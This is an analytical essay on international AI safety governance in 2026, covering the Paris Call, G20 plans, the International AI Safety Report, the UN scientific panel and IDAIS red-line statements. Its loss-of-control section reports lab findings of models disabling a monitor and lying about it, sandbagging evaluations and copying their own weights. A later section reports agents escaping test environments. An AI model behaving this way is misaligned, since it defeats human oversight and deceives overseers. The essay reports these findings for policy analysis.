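None of the 20 countries is home to a leading frontier developer, which limits what they can do directly, but they do have customers. A group that includes Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia could refuse to let companies sell an untested model in its markets, and developers would probably take that seriously. The EU has already shown that it can regulate foreign companies in this way. But the Call contains no such threat, and no other penalty for ignoring it.

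### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

President Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. The French presidency posted the resulting text that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It covers loss of control and misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has little in common with the Paris statement of February 2025.

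It also differs from the Call for Control because companies signed it together with states and promised to do some of the work themselves. The full text on Government.nl has three commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a public repository of testing methods and possibly results. This could help outsiders compare different developers' tests, which is difficult under the company safety frameworks. How much it helps will depend largely on what companies count as sensitive. Developers have the best reason to withhold results on biological weapons, which are the results governments most need.

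The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised fail-safe mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". That last phrase is a real advance because it covers a model like Astra before its release.

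The shutdown promise applies only to operations within the developer's control. This is enough for a model on the company's own servers. But several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, publish model weights, and once they do, thousands of people may be running copies that the company cannot switch off. A developer also could not shut down a system that had copied itself to someone else's computer, one of the dangers that ministers described at Seoul. The signatories acknowledged that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and recognised "the importance of addressing that risk", but they did not agree on a way to do it.

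Signatories also pledged to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This pledge imposes some requirements in the EU but none in a country without such standards.

The third commitment is to share information about incidents and give early warning. Its opening sentence is firm, but the details are weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, reporting serious ones quickly, and exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They did not name anyone to receive the reports or set a deadline. The promise on whistleblowers is clearer. Governments promised confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and a journalist could check in a year whether those channels exist.

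Published lists of signatories differ:

| List | Date | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada | 9 November 2026 | Six | Ten |
| Government.nl | 10 November 2026 | Nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK | Nine: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia |
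| The Next Web | 10 November 2026, evening | Six: the Dutch list without Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK | Ten: the Dutch list plus Sakana AI |

The last row comes from *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article appeared later in the day than the Dutch list but includes fewer states, perhaps because Stanciuc worked from the previous day's announcement. That would explain the three extra governments on the Dutch list but not the missing company. If the Dutch list is right, Britain joined a text that covers national security, which it had found lacking in the Paris statement.

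The absences matter more than the discrepancies. The US did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on either of the detailed lists. Only five of the 20 states that first backed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) appear on the Dutch list. The others may have been more willing to ask other people to act than to take on commitments themselves, and some may not have been at the meeting.

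CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. Like the Seoul commitments, it leaves each company to set its own limits. If two developers ran the same test and both found that their models give an amateur substantial help with a pathogen, they would publish the result in the same format. One could then stop while the other went ahead, and both would fully comply with the text.

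The complaint is justified, because the Call for Control included capability thresholds and the Paris Call, which cites it, does not contain the word "thresholds". The most likely reason is that companies were also signing the Paris Call. Because they took part, the people who would have to carry out the promises on disclosure and shutdown made those promises themselves, but they also had a say in the wording. Common tests could still lead to common limits later, because governments need to agree on how to measure capabilities before they can agree on a maximum.

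### The G7, Shanghai, US–China talks and the G20

The United States belongs to the G7 but has not joined the Call for Control or the Paris Call. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders had lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. Discussions of AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of information about incidents, but Tanner and colleagues give most attention to a declaration on protecting children online. The G7 also has the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme begun in 2023 under which frontier developers report how they manage risk. Officials updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it.

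China is trying to build a permanent institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Fu described it to the Security Council as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. It mainly aims to help members develop AI and narrow the gap with richer countries. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised pointed out that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and said it was more about appearances than commitments. The organisation also fits badly with Fu's warnings about exclusive groups and his support for the UN as the main channel. The United States has its own group, the supply-chain alliance Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Several participants feared that the two groups would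 push other countries into rival camps.

The US and China, which have most of the world's frontier AI developers, also hold direct talks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not machines, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Xi visited Washington the day after the Security Council meeting, and he and President Trump endorsed a formal dialogue on AI. The US also proposed a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that the channel is for now an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Yang thinks a hotline is the wrong model, because a few states hold nuclear weapons in known places under a chain of command, whereas AI models spread across borders and anyone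 may cause an incident. This argument is persuasive for misuse but less persuasive for loss of control inside a frontier laboratory, since most of those laboratories are in the two countries that the hotline connects. Kratsios's objection to a global structure did not extend to bilateral reporting. In the same week, his government offered China a version of the incident reporting that all four speakers had requested.

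Britain hopes to bring these governments together through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November Downing Street announced that it would pursue a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the US, China, India and Russia, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, so any one of those governments could block commitments it does not already accept. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. Waiting for a G20 agreement would therefore delay the bill, although Parliament could regulate Google DeepMind, which is based in London, without other countries'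 consent.

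## Scientific assessments commissioned by governments

Governments that disagree about how to control AI have found it easier to ask scientists to review the evidence, and two international efforts now do this. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 after negotiations between governments, according to Onmanorama (2026). Both efforts review existing research and do not run experiments. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

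### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the report and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026). Staff at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, share the administrative work.

Bengio led a team of 33 writers for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a full draft to 24 senior researchers, the advisers governments had nominated, and reviewers from companies and civil society groups. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which could therefore comment on passages about their own products. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate", and Bengio had "ultimate responsibility" for the text.

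The government nominees who advised Bengio and colleagues gave "technical feedback only". Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency. The writers can keep a paragraph that a nominee objects to, so they can publish findings that a government dislikes. But because the government never agreed to those findings, it can easily ignore them. Governments have much more power over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

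The contributors have not all agreed to the findings either. According to the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any particular writer or adviser, or even of Bengio. Everyone who signs an expert statement accepts its wording, though such statements are much shorter.

### The editions and the governments behind them

| Date | Publication | What was new |
|---|---|---|
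| May 2024 | Interim report, for the Seoul summit | First joint review of the evidence |
| January 2025 | First full edition, for the Paris summit | Extreme risks, along with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage |
| October and November 2025 | Two short updates | Recent changes in capabilities, then in safeguards |
| February 2026 | Second full edition, for the New Delhi summit | Only "emerging risks" at the frontier, with forecasts and scenarios for 2030 |

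The interim report and the first full edition both had advisers from 30 countries, including the United States and China. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The list still includes China but no longer includes the United States, and the report gives no reason. Its publicity refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The total is 32, so this is accurate, but it makes the American absence easy to miss.

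The US government, which has the most power over frontier developers, no longer has a nominee on the advisory panel. The report probably lost little expertise as a result, since many of its writers work at American universities and American companies reviewed the draft.

Between 2025 and 2026, the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, leaving out broader social issues. It explained that scientific understanding of the frontier risks was the most limited and that other groups, including the UN panel, could cover the rest. Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, by contrast, governments dropped catastrophic risk from their declarations and kept access and development.

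The 2026 edition, published on 3 February, has a foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, which draws attention to "dangerous capability thresholds" and describes India as having a key role in global AI safety. Less than three weeks later, India published a summit declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

### Biological and cyber misuse

The 2026 edition's conclusions on biological weapons rest on several kinds of evidence. Leading models match or beat experts on tests of relevant knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But making a weapon takes much more than answering questions well, so researchers also run "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with the internet alone.

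Earlier uplift studies found little or no benefit from AI. Anthropic's more recent test of its own Claude Opus 4 model found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, but the participants worked on stand-ins for the real task. Some experts argue that a novice would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. Bengio and colleagues conclude that "substantial uncertainty" remains about how much AI adds to the overall risk.

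Several developers nevertheless added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This is weaker than finding that the models would help. Better evidence will be hard to get because a realistic experiment might break national security law or the treaty on biological weapons, and companies and governments keep some results secret. Safeguards are less common in specialised biological models. One survey found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any.

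The assessment expresses more confidence about cyberattacks, citing "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decisions. The assessment expresses much less confidence that AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. It also leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

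A table in the cyber chapter lists separate ratings of AI's contribution to each trend. For example, AI has "very likely" contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but its contribution to data theft appears limited. Separate ratings are more useful to a security agency than a single verdict on AI and cybercrime.

The report's summary is less careful in places. According to the summary, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", but the organisers had planted those vulnerabilities, as the chapter explains. Finding planted flaws is still impressive, but nobody could calculate such a percentage for ordinary software, because nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains. An official who read only the summary would get too strong an impression.

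### Loss of control

On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues conclude that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", on evidence published before December 2025.

They think three conditions would have to hold at the same time. A system would need the ability to undermine human control. It would also need a tendency to use that ability, either because someone directed it to or because training gave it goals its developers did not intend. Finally, people would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or a power grid.

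The laboratory evidence mostly concerns what models are able to do. When researchers told one model to achieve a goal "at all costs", it disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests after learning that high scores would restrict their release. In another study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own weights, and it copied them to a new server.

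There was also contrary evidence. AI agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. No model had combined all the necessary abilities over a long period outside a laboratory. But the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the assessment predicted that this evidence would change.

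Where experts disagree, the report describes each position and cites the people who hold it. Some experts consider loss of control implausible because they think AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others take seriously outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

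This is a fair account of the argument, but it doesn't give a probability of loss of control or indicate how many experts hold each view, which only surveys can show.

The contributors have a wide range of opinions. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of extinction, were senior advisers. Arvind Narayanan was also a senior adviser, and he and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, argue that AI is better understood as a normal technology than as a coming superintelligence. None of them had to endorse the text, so their participation is evidence that the writers heard both sides, but not that the two sides agree.

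### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face under this uncertainty. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that may be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a danger that governments could have reduced.

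Rules based on computing power illustrate the danger of acting early. Some governments require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the legal threshold.

Waiting for conclusive evidence can be dangerous, as with biological weapons. Researchers cannot run the most informative experiments, so an attack might be the first conclusive evidence that AI helps amateurs make such a weapon.

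Which course is better in this dilemma depends on the likelihood of harm and the costs involved. Suppose a testing rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $500 billion, and a government can repeal it after three years if it proves useless. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the rule costs $3 billion over the three years and prevents an expected $7.5 billion of damage. If the chance is 0.1% a year, it prevents only $0.75 billion. The rule pays for itself only if the annual chance is above 0.4%.

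These numbers are invented, but they show why more reports may not settle the policy argument. The Safety Report gives no probability for the catastrophe, so two ministers could accept all its findings and still disagree about the rule. A larger catastrophe would justify the rule at a lower probability, but if the rule were hard to repeal, the probability would have to be higher to justify it.

Part of the dilemma is avoidable. The writers point out that developers often know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how a model did on internal tests, but do not tell governments. Laws that require disclosure and incident reporting would provide some of the missing evidence sooner, and would be worth having even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than feared. The UN panel similarly calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and suggests harder tests, better methods for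 examining how models work internally, and monitoring after release.

### How the UN panel works

The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN selected the members from across 140 countries. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms, based on their expertise and a balance of regions and sexes. They first met in March and published less than four months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

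The table compares the two bodies based on the 2026 Safety Report and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
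| Last word on the text | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Support | Secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN secretariat, with support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

"Broad consensus" means members generally agree with the findings but need not endorse every point. The report does not record who disagreed with what.

The panel concludes that the gap between rapidly improving AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. The panel is as cautious as the Safety Report about biological and chemical weapons. It thinks AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the size of the danger.

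Bengio told UN News that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). This is true, but scientists with very different estimates of the danger could all agree with it.

Resolution 79/325 also limits the panel's mandate to the non-military domain, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological weapons where they concern the military. This is a large gap, because some of the most dangerous uses of AI may be those that governments pursue themselves.

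### The refusal to recommend policies

The panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. Bengio said that recommendations would "pollute" its work, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The reasoning is that a government that opposes a new treaty can still use a report that does not recommend one. American officials were rejecting any global governance of AI, and recommendations could have given them a reason to dismiss the evidence as well.

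The panel did not fully keep to this. It writes that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", describes AI agents as a change that "demands action", and argues that governance should move from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. These are policy recommendations, although the panel does not label them as such. The Safety Report avoids recommendations more consistently. Its chapters generally end by describing the trade-offs that officials face and leave the choice to them.

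In a speech at the Security Council in September, Bengio called for licensing. He is entitled to his own views, but the speech makes it harder to separate the two assessments from policy advocacy, and a government that opposes licensing could cite it as a reason to distrust them both.

### Who chooses the experts, and whom they answer to

The Safety Report has 33 writers, who come from a narrow set of institutions. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, lists an employer based outside Europe and North America. Several work for organisations that specialise in risks from advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They know the research well, but they may also have chosen the field because they were already worried about these risks.

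Governments from every region nominated advisers to the report, and the team included sceptics. The report's conclusion that existing systems could not cause a loss of control also suggests that the group did not set out to alarm readers. Bengio's influence is easier to see in small choices. For example, the report describes a safety method in which systems that make predictions but pursue no goals are used to check less trustworthy ones. This is also the research programme of LawZero, the non-profit where he is scientific director.

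The UN panel is geographically broader than the Safety Report's group of advisers. Eight of the panel's 40 members come from African countries, while three of the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the report are African. Russia, Iran and Pakistan have members on the UN panel but no nominees among the report's advisers.

Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the UN's AI panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have a larger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide support for making the panel independent of technology companies. Its members now serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other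 source.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the UN's scientific panel on AI "fully independent" at the *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (United Nations, 2026). A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel's report had not established that the panel was independent. They wanted to know how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

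Their criticism is justified. The panel's report lists each member's country but not their employer, so it does not show which members work for AI companies, whereas the Safety Report prints an affiliation beside almost every contributor's name. A promise to refuse instructions also does not address financial interests, which can influence judgment even when no one gives instructions.

The panel's independence from the UN is another problem. United Nations University staff helped to draft and edit the report, although they answered to the panel on its content, and UN agencies supplied the rapporteurs. The report describes the UN as "the foremost global forum" for risks of this kind, calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks with developers, and mentions Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI as a possible help. The members may sincerely believe all this, but a panel that depends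 on the UN is a poor judge of whether the UN should have a larger role.

### Two bodies that share a chair

The Safety Report and the UN report overlap in subject and people, so having both looks wasteful. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who were senior advisers to the Safety Report, are members of the UN panel. Mila, which helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, says several members of its community contributed to the UN report.

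The usual defence of having two bodies is that they do different jobs. The Safety Report has long technical chapters on a few dangers, while the UN panel covers topics from crop forecasts to chatbots and suicide, and gives loss of control only a few paragraphs. The UN report can also reach governments that distrust a British project. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues credited it with extending the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. This is useful because governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Global Dialogue.

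The overlap matters more when people treat the two reports as separate confirmation of the same findings. Participants in that discussion saw "convergence" between them on biosecurity, jobs and personal autonomy. Some of this agreement must come from the evidence itself, but some comes from the UN panel relying on the Safety Report, as it does when describing the evidence dilemma. If Bengio's team had made a mistake there, the panel could easily have repeated it.

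### How quickly the findings age

Four months after the Safety Report's evidence cutoff, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The UN panel reports that the best models in 2026 scored 83.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

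The February edition of the Safety Report correctly stated that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous cyberattack. By the summer, AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, and in September OpenAI classified its Astra model as a critical cyber risk. An official who relied on the February edition for a decision in the autumn would have seriously underestimated what models could do.

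Two other findings have lasted better because they do not depend on a particular model's score: tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and developers know more than governments. A government could still use those chapters to design a testing law, but would need newer evidence to decide which models the law should cover.

The UN report shows some signs of haste. According to its summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but a later chapter gives the figure as roughly 60%, for the United States alone, compared with 1940. The panel also describes the jump in Firefox fixes as a 1,000% increase, when the increase calculated from its own numbers is at least 1,300%. These errors do not affect the main conclusions, but a longer review might have caught them. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the UN's climate panel takes six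 to seven years over each assessment, which allows an extensive review of drafts.

Short reports between the main editions are a sensible compromise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups publish every six months, and more often on urgent topics. They would release a preliminary draft immediately and a final version after wider consultation. The Safety Report's two updates in late 2025 served a similar purpose. The UN panel plans thematic briefs. The subjects it has named so far include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but not loss of control or biological weapons.

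The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026) and will inform the Global Dialogue's session in New York in May. If the panel stops collecting evidence two months before publication, as the Safety Report did, governments will be discussing models that developers have already replaced.

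## Joint statements from small meetings of scientists

Scientists who write assessments for governments mostly leave policy to officials, but some of them also meet in private and publish joint recommendations for governments and companies. The main series of these meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), with five meetings since October 2023. A few dozen researchers and policy experts, most of them from China, North America and Europe, meet for two to four days, negotiate a statement and sign it as individuals.

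### Who convenes the meetings

Four computer scientists started the series: Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and Zhang used to be president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. It began inside FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS discloses nothing about funding except that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. Partner organisations help host the meetings, and one of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds its own models.

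Diplomats call this kind of meeting Track II, meaning that private citizens discuss a problem between their countries alongside any official (Track I) talks. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to running such events, came out on the day the group published its first statement. It draws partly on research into earlier unofficial diplomacy, and covers both the benefits of dialogues and the harm that badly run ones could do. Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so some of this advice came from an organiser.

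Scientists at unofficial meetings can agree to stronger statements than governments can because their signatures commit only themselves. A minister who endorses a statement may have to defend it at home, and other governments will quote it in later negotiations. At Bletchley, governments dropped a British warning that AI systems might seek influence. Four months later, scientists in Beijing, about half of them Chinese, agreed that no AI system should seek power, though none of the signatories had the authority to implement this.

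### Five meetings, 2023 to 2026

The numbers in this table come from the names that IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists for the first four meetings. The organisers' lists for Beijing differ by one name.

| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
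| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 or 25 | 13 | A list of five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | 32 | 12 | Emergency plans, early-warning thresholds and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | A finding that some existing systems already undermine human control |
| London, April 2026 | Includes the four founders | At least 2 | A dated forecast about cyberattacks |

The Oxford group met at Ditchley Park on 18–20 October 2023 and published its statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the text, in which the signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". This was a stronger claim than the governments at Bletchley made.

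The scientists asked governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits, and register every model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies. Their most drastic proposal was to make developers shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, but they did not say what the red lines were.

The Beijing meeting supplied them. This table condenses IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

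| Red line | What the signatories wanted to rule out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or create another of similar ability, without explicit human approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's own power and influence |
| Weapons | Substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or breaches of the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
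| Cyberattacks | The ability to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | The ability to consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether a system might cross the other lines |

To enforce these limits, countries would adopt matching national rules, and an international audit would check them. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. This could influence even a developer whose own government did not care about the limits, because the developer could not sell its AI abroad. But the largest markets, including the US and China, would have to act together.

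The Beijing signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and two senior people from Chinese companies, Zhipu AI chief executive Zhang Peng and ByteDance head of research Li Hang. Two months later, at the Seoul summit, Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework, but it had not done so by June 2026. A chief executive's signature on a scientists' statement therefore may not show what the company will do.

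The signatories in Venice declared AI safety a "global public good". Economists use this term for something that benefits everyone once it exists, so each country is tempted to let others pay for it. The Oxford statement had also used the phrase, but the Chinese version of that statement said "common interest", while the Chinese version of the Venice statement uses the economists' term.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. National authorities would agree on emergency plans, including model registration, incident reports and "tripwires". Developers of the most capable models would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for research into verification, so that states could check developers' claims and eventually each other's.

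The early-warning thresholds determine when a safety case is due. They are set below the red lines, so a model reaches one while there is still time to respond. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. Once a model crosses it, the developer must submit the safety case, and a government could require independent experts to approve that case before any more training. Many of the companies' own thresholds work similarly, except that the company gives the approval.

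*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Nathan Gardels, gives a slightly different version of the text. It sets a target for the research funds of one-third of all spending on AI research and development, whereas the IDAIS version has only "a significant fraction". The Oxford and Beijing statements had also used one-third. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, so he probably had a genuine draft.

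The Shanghai meeting focused on deception. The signatories said that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed such risks mostly in the future. The signatories wanted developers to test models rigorously before and after release, governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design. They treated a red line as an action that AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing red lines had prohibited abilities.

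The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The declaration focused on misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, and mentioned loss of control only as a later danger. The signatories predicted that within a year even such actors with "minimal capacity" would be able to mount some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They said the US and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response.

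For cyberattacks, the London group wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Defenders would get early access to a model to repair flaws before attackers could use the model to find them. For biology, the group's priorities included compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and removing dangerous material from training data.

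Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese, but the two versions give different figures for what is at stake. The English text refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the official Chinese translation refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. None of the demands depends on these figures.

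Choosing misuse as the subject may have made agreement easier. The American and Chinese governments both want to stop terrorists, whereas a limit on autonomous AI would restrict their own companies. Two months earlier, a separate group of American and Chinese experts had taken the same approach in NTI's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which called for cooperation to keep non-state actors from misusing modern biology.

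### A paper in Science

Several of the same people made a longer argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which first circulated in October 2023. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. The 25 authors worked in the US, Canada, China, the UK, Germany and Israel, and included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They called it a "consensus paper", but acknowledged that researchers did not agree on exactly how extreme risks arise or how to manage them.

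To get around that disagreement, they mainly proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Such a rule can be acceptable both to people who expect slow progress, since it may never apply, and to people who expect fast progress, since it will apply in time. Safety cases have the same advantage, because a developer can easily show that a weak model is safe.

The paper also contains proposals that are more coercive than those in any summit declaration. The authors wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt development if a system showed worrying abilities. Auditors would get access to a model from the start of its development. Developers would be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Developers and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety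 and ethical use. The authors estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

At least eight of the paper's 25 authors also signed one or more of the IDAIS statements. The paper gives their reasons in more detail, but it is not independent support for the statements' conclusions.

### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries held a larger meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to seek agreement on research, but not on policy. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Chinese universities and several government safety institutes, and they contributed as individuals.

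According to Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), a committee of eight drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. Participants commented in writing and at the meeting, and the final version kept to points of broad agreement. It sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use.

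The authors hoped that competitors would cooperate on "areas of mutual interest". They compared this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash harms the whole industry. Similarly, an American and a Chinese laboratory could both benefit from a better test for deception without agreeing on who should regulate them.

This explains why so many people could take part, but it limits what their agreement means. A researcher who opposes every law proposed in Beijing or Venice could support all the research priorities. The Singapore text is good evidence that scientists in rival countries consider the same technical problems important, but it contains no guidance for governments on what to do if nobody solves those problems.

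The second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries, now including staff from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* added a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. The contributors describe it as "not a policy document", but they take a view on policy when they write that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

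### Testing the cyberattack red line

The Beijing signatories wanted scientists to turn the red lines into practical tests before there was a serious risk of crossing them. This is hard to do for the line on cyberattacks, for example.

The provision rules out any system that is "able to" carry out certain attacks. A system can violate it without having attacked anyone, and even good safeguards do not make the system compliant if it still has the ability. "Autonomously" presumably allows a person to choose the target but not to guide each step. The provision does not specify an amount for "serious financial losses", so a tester would have to choose one, such as $10 million.

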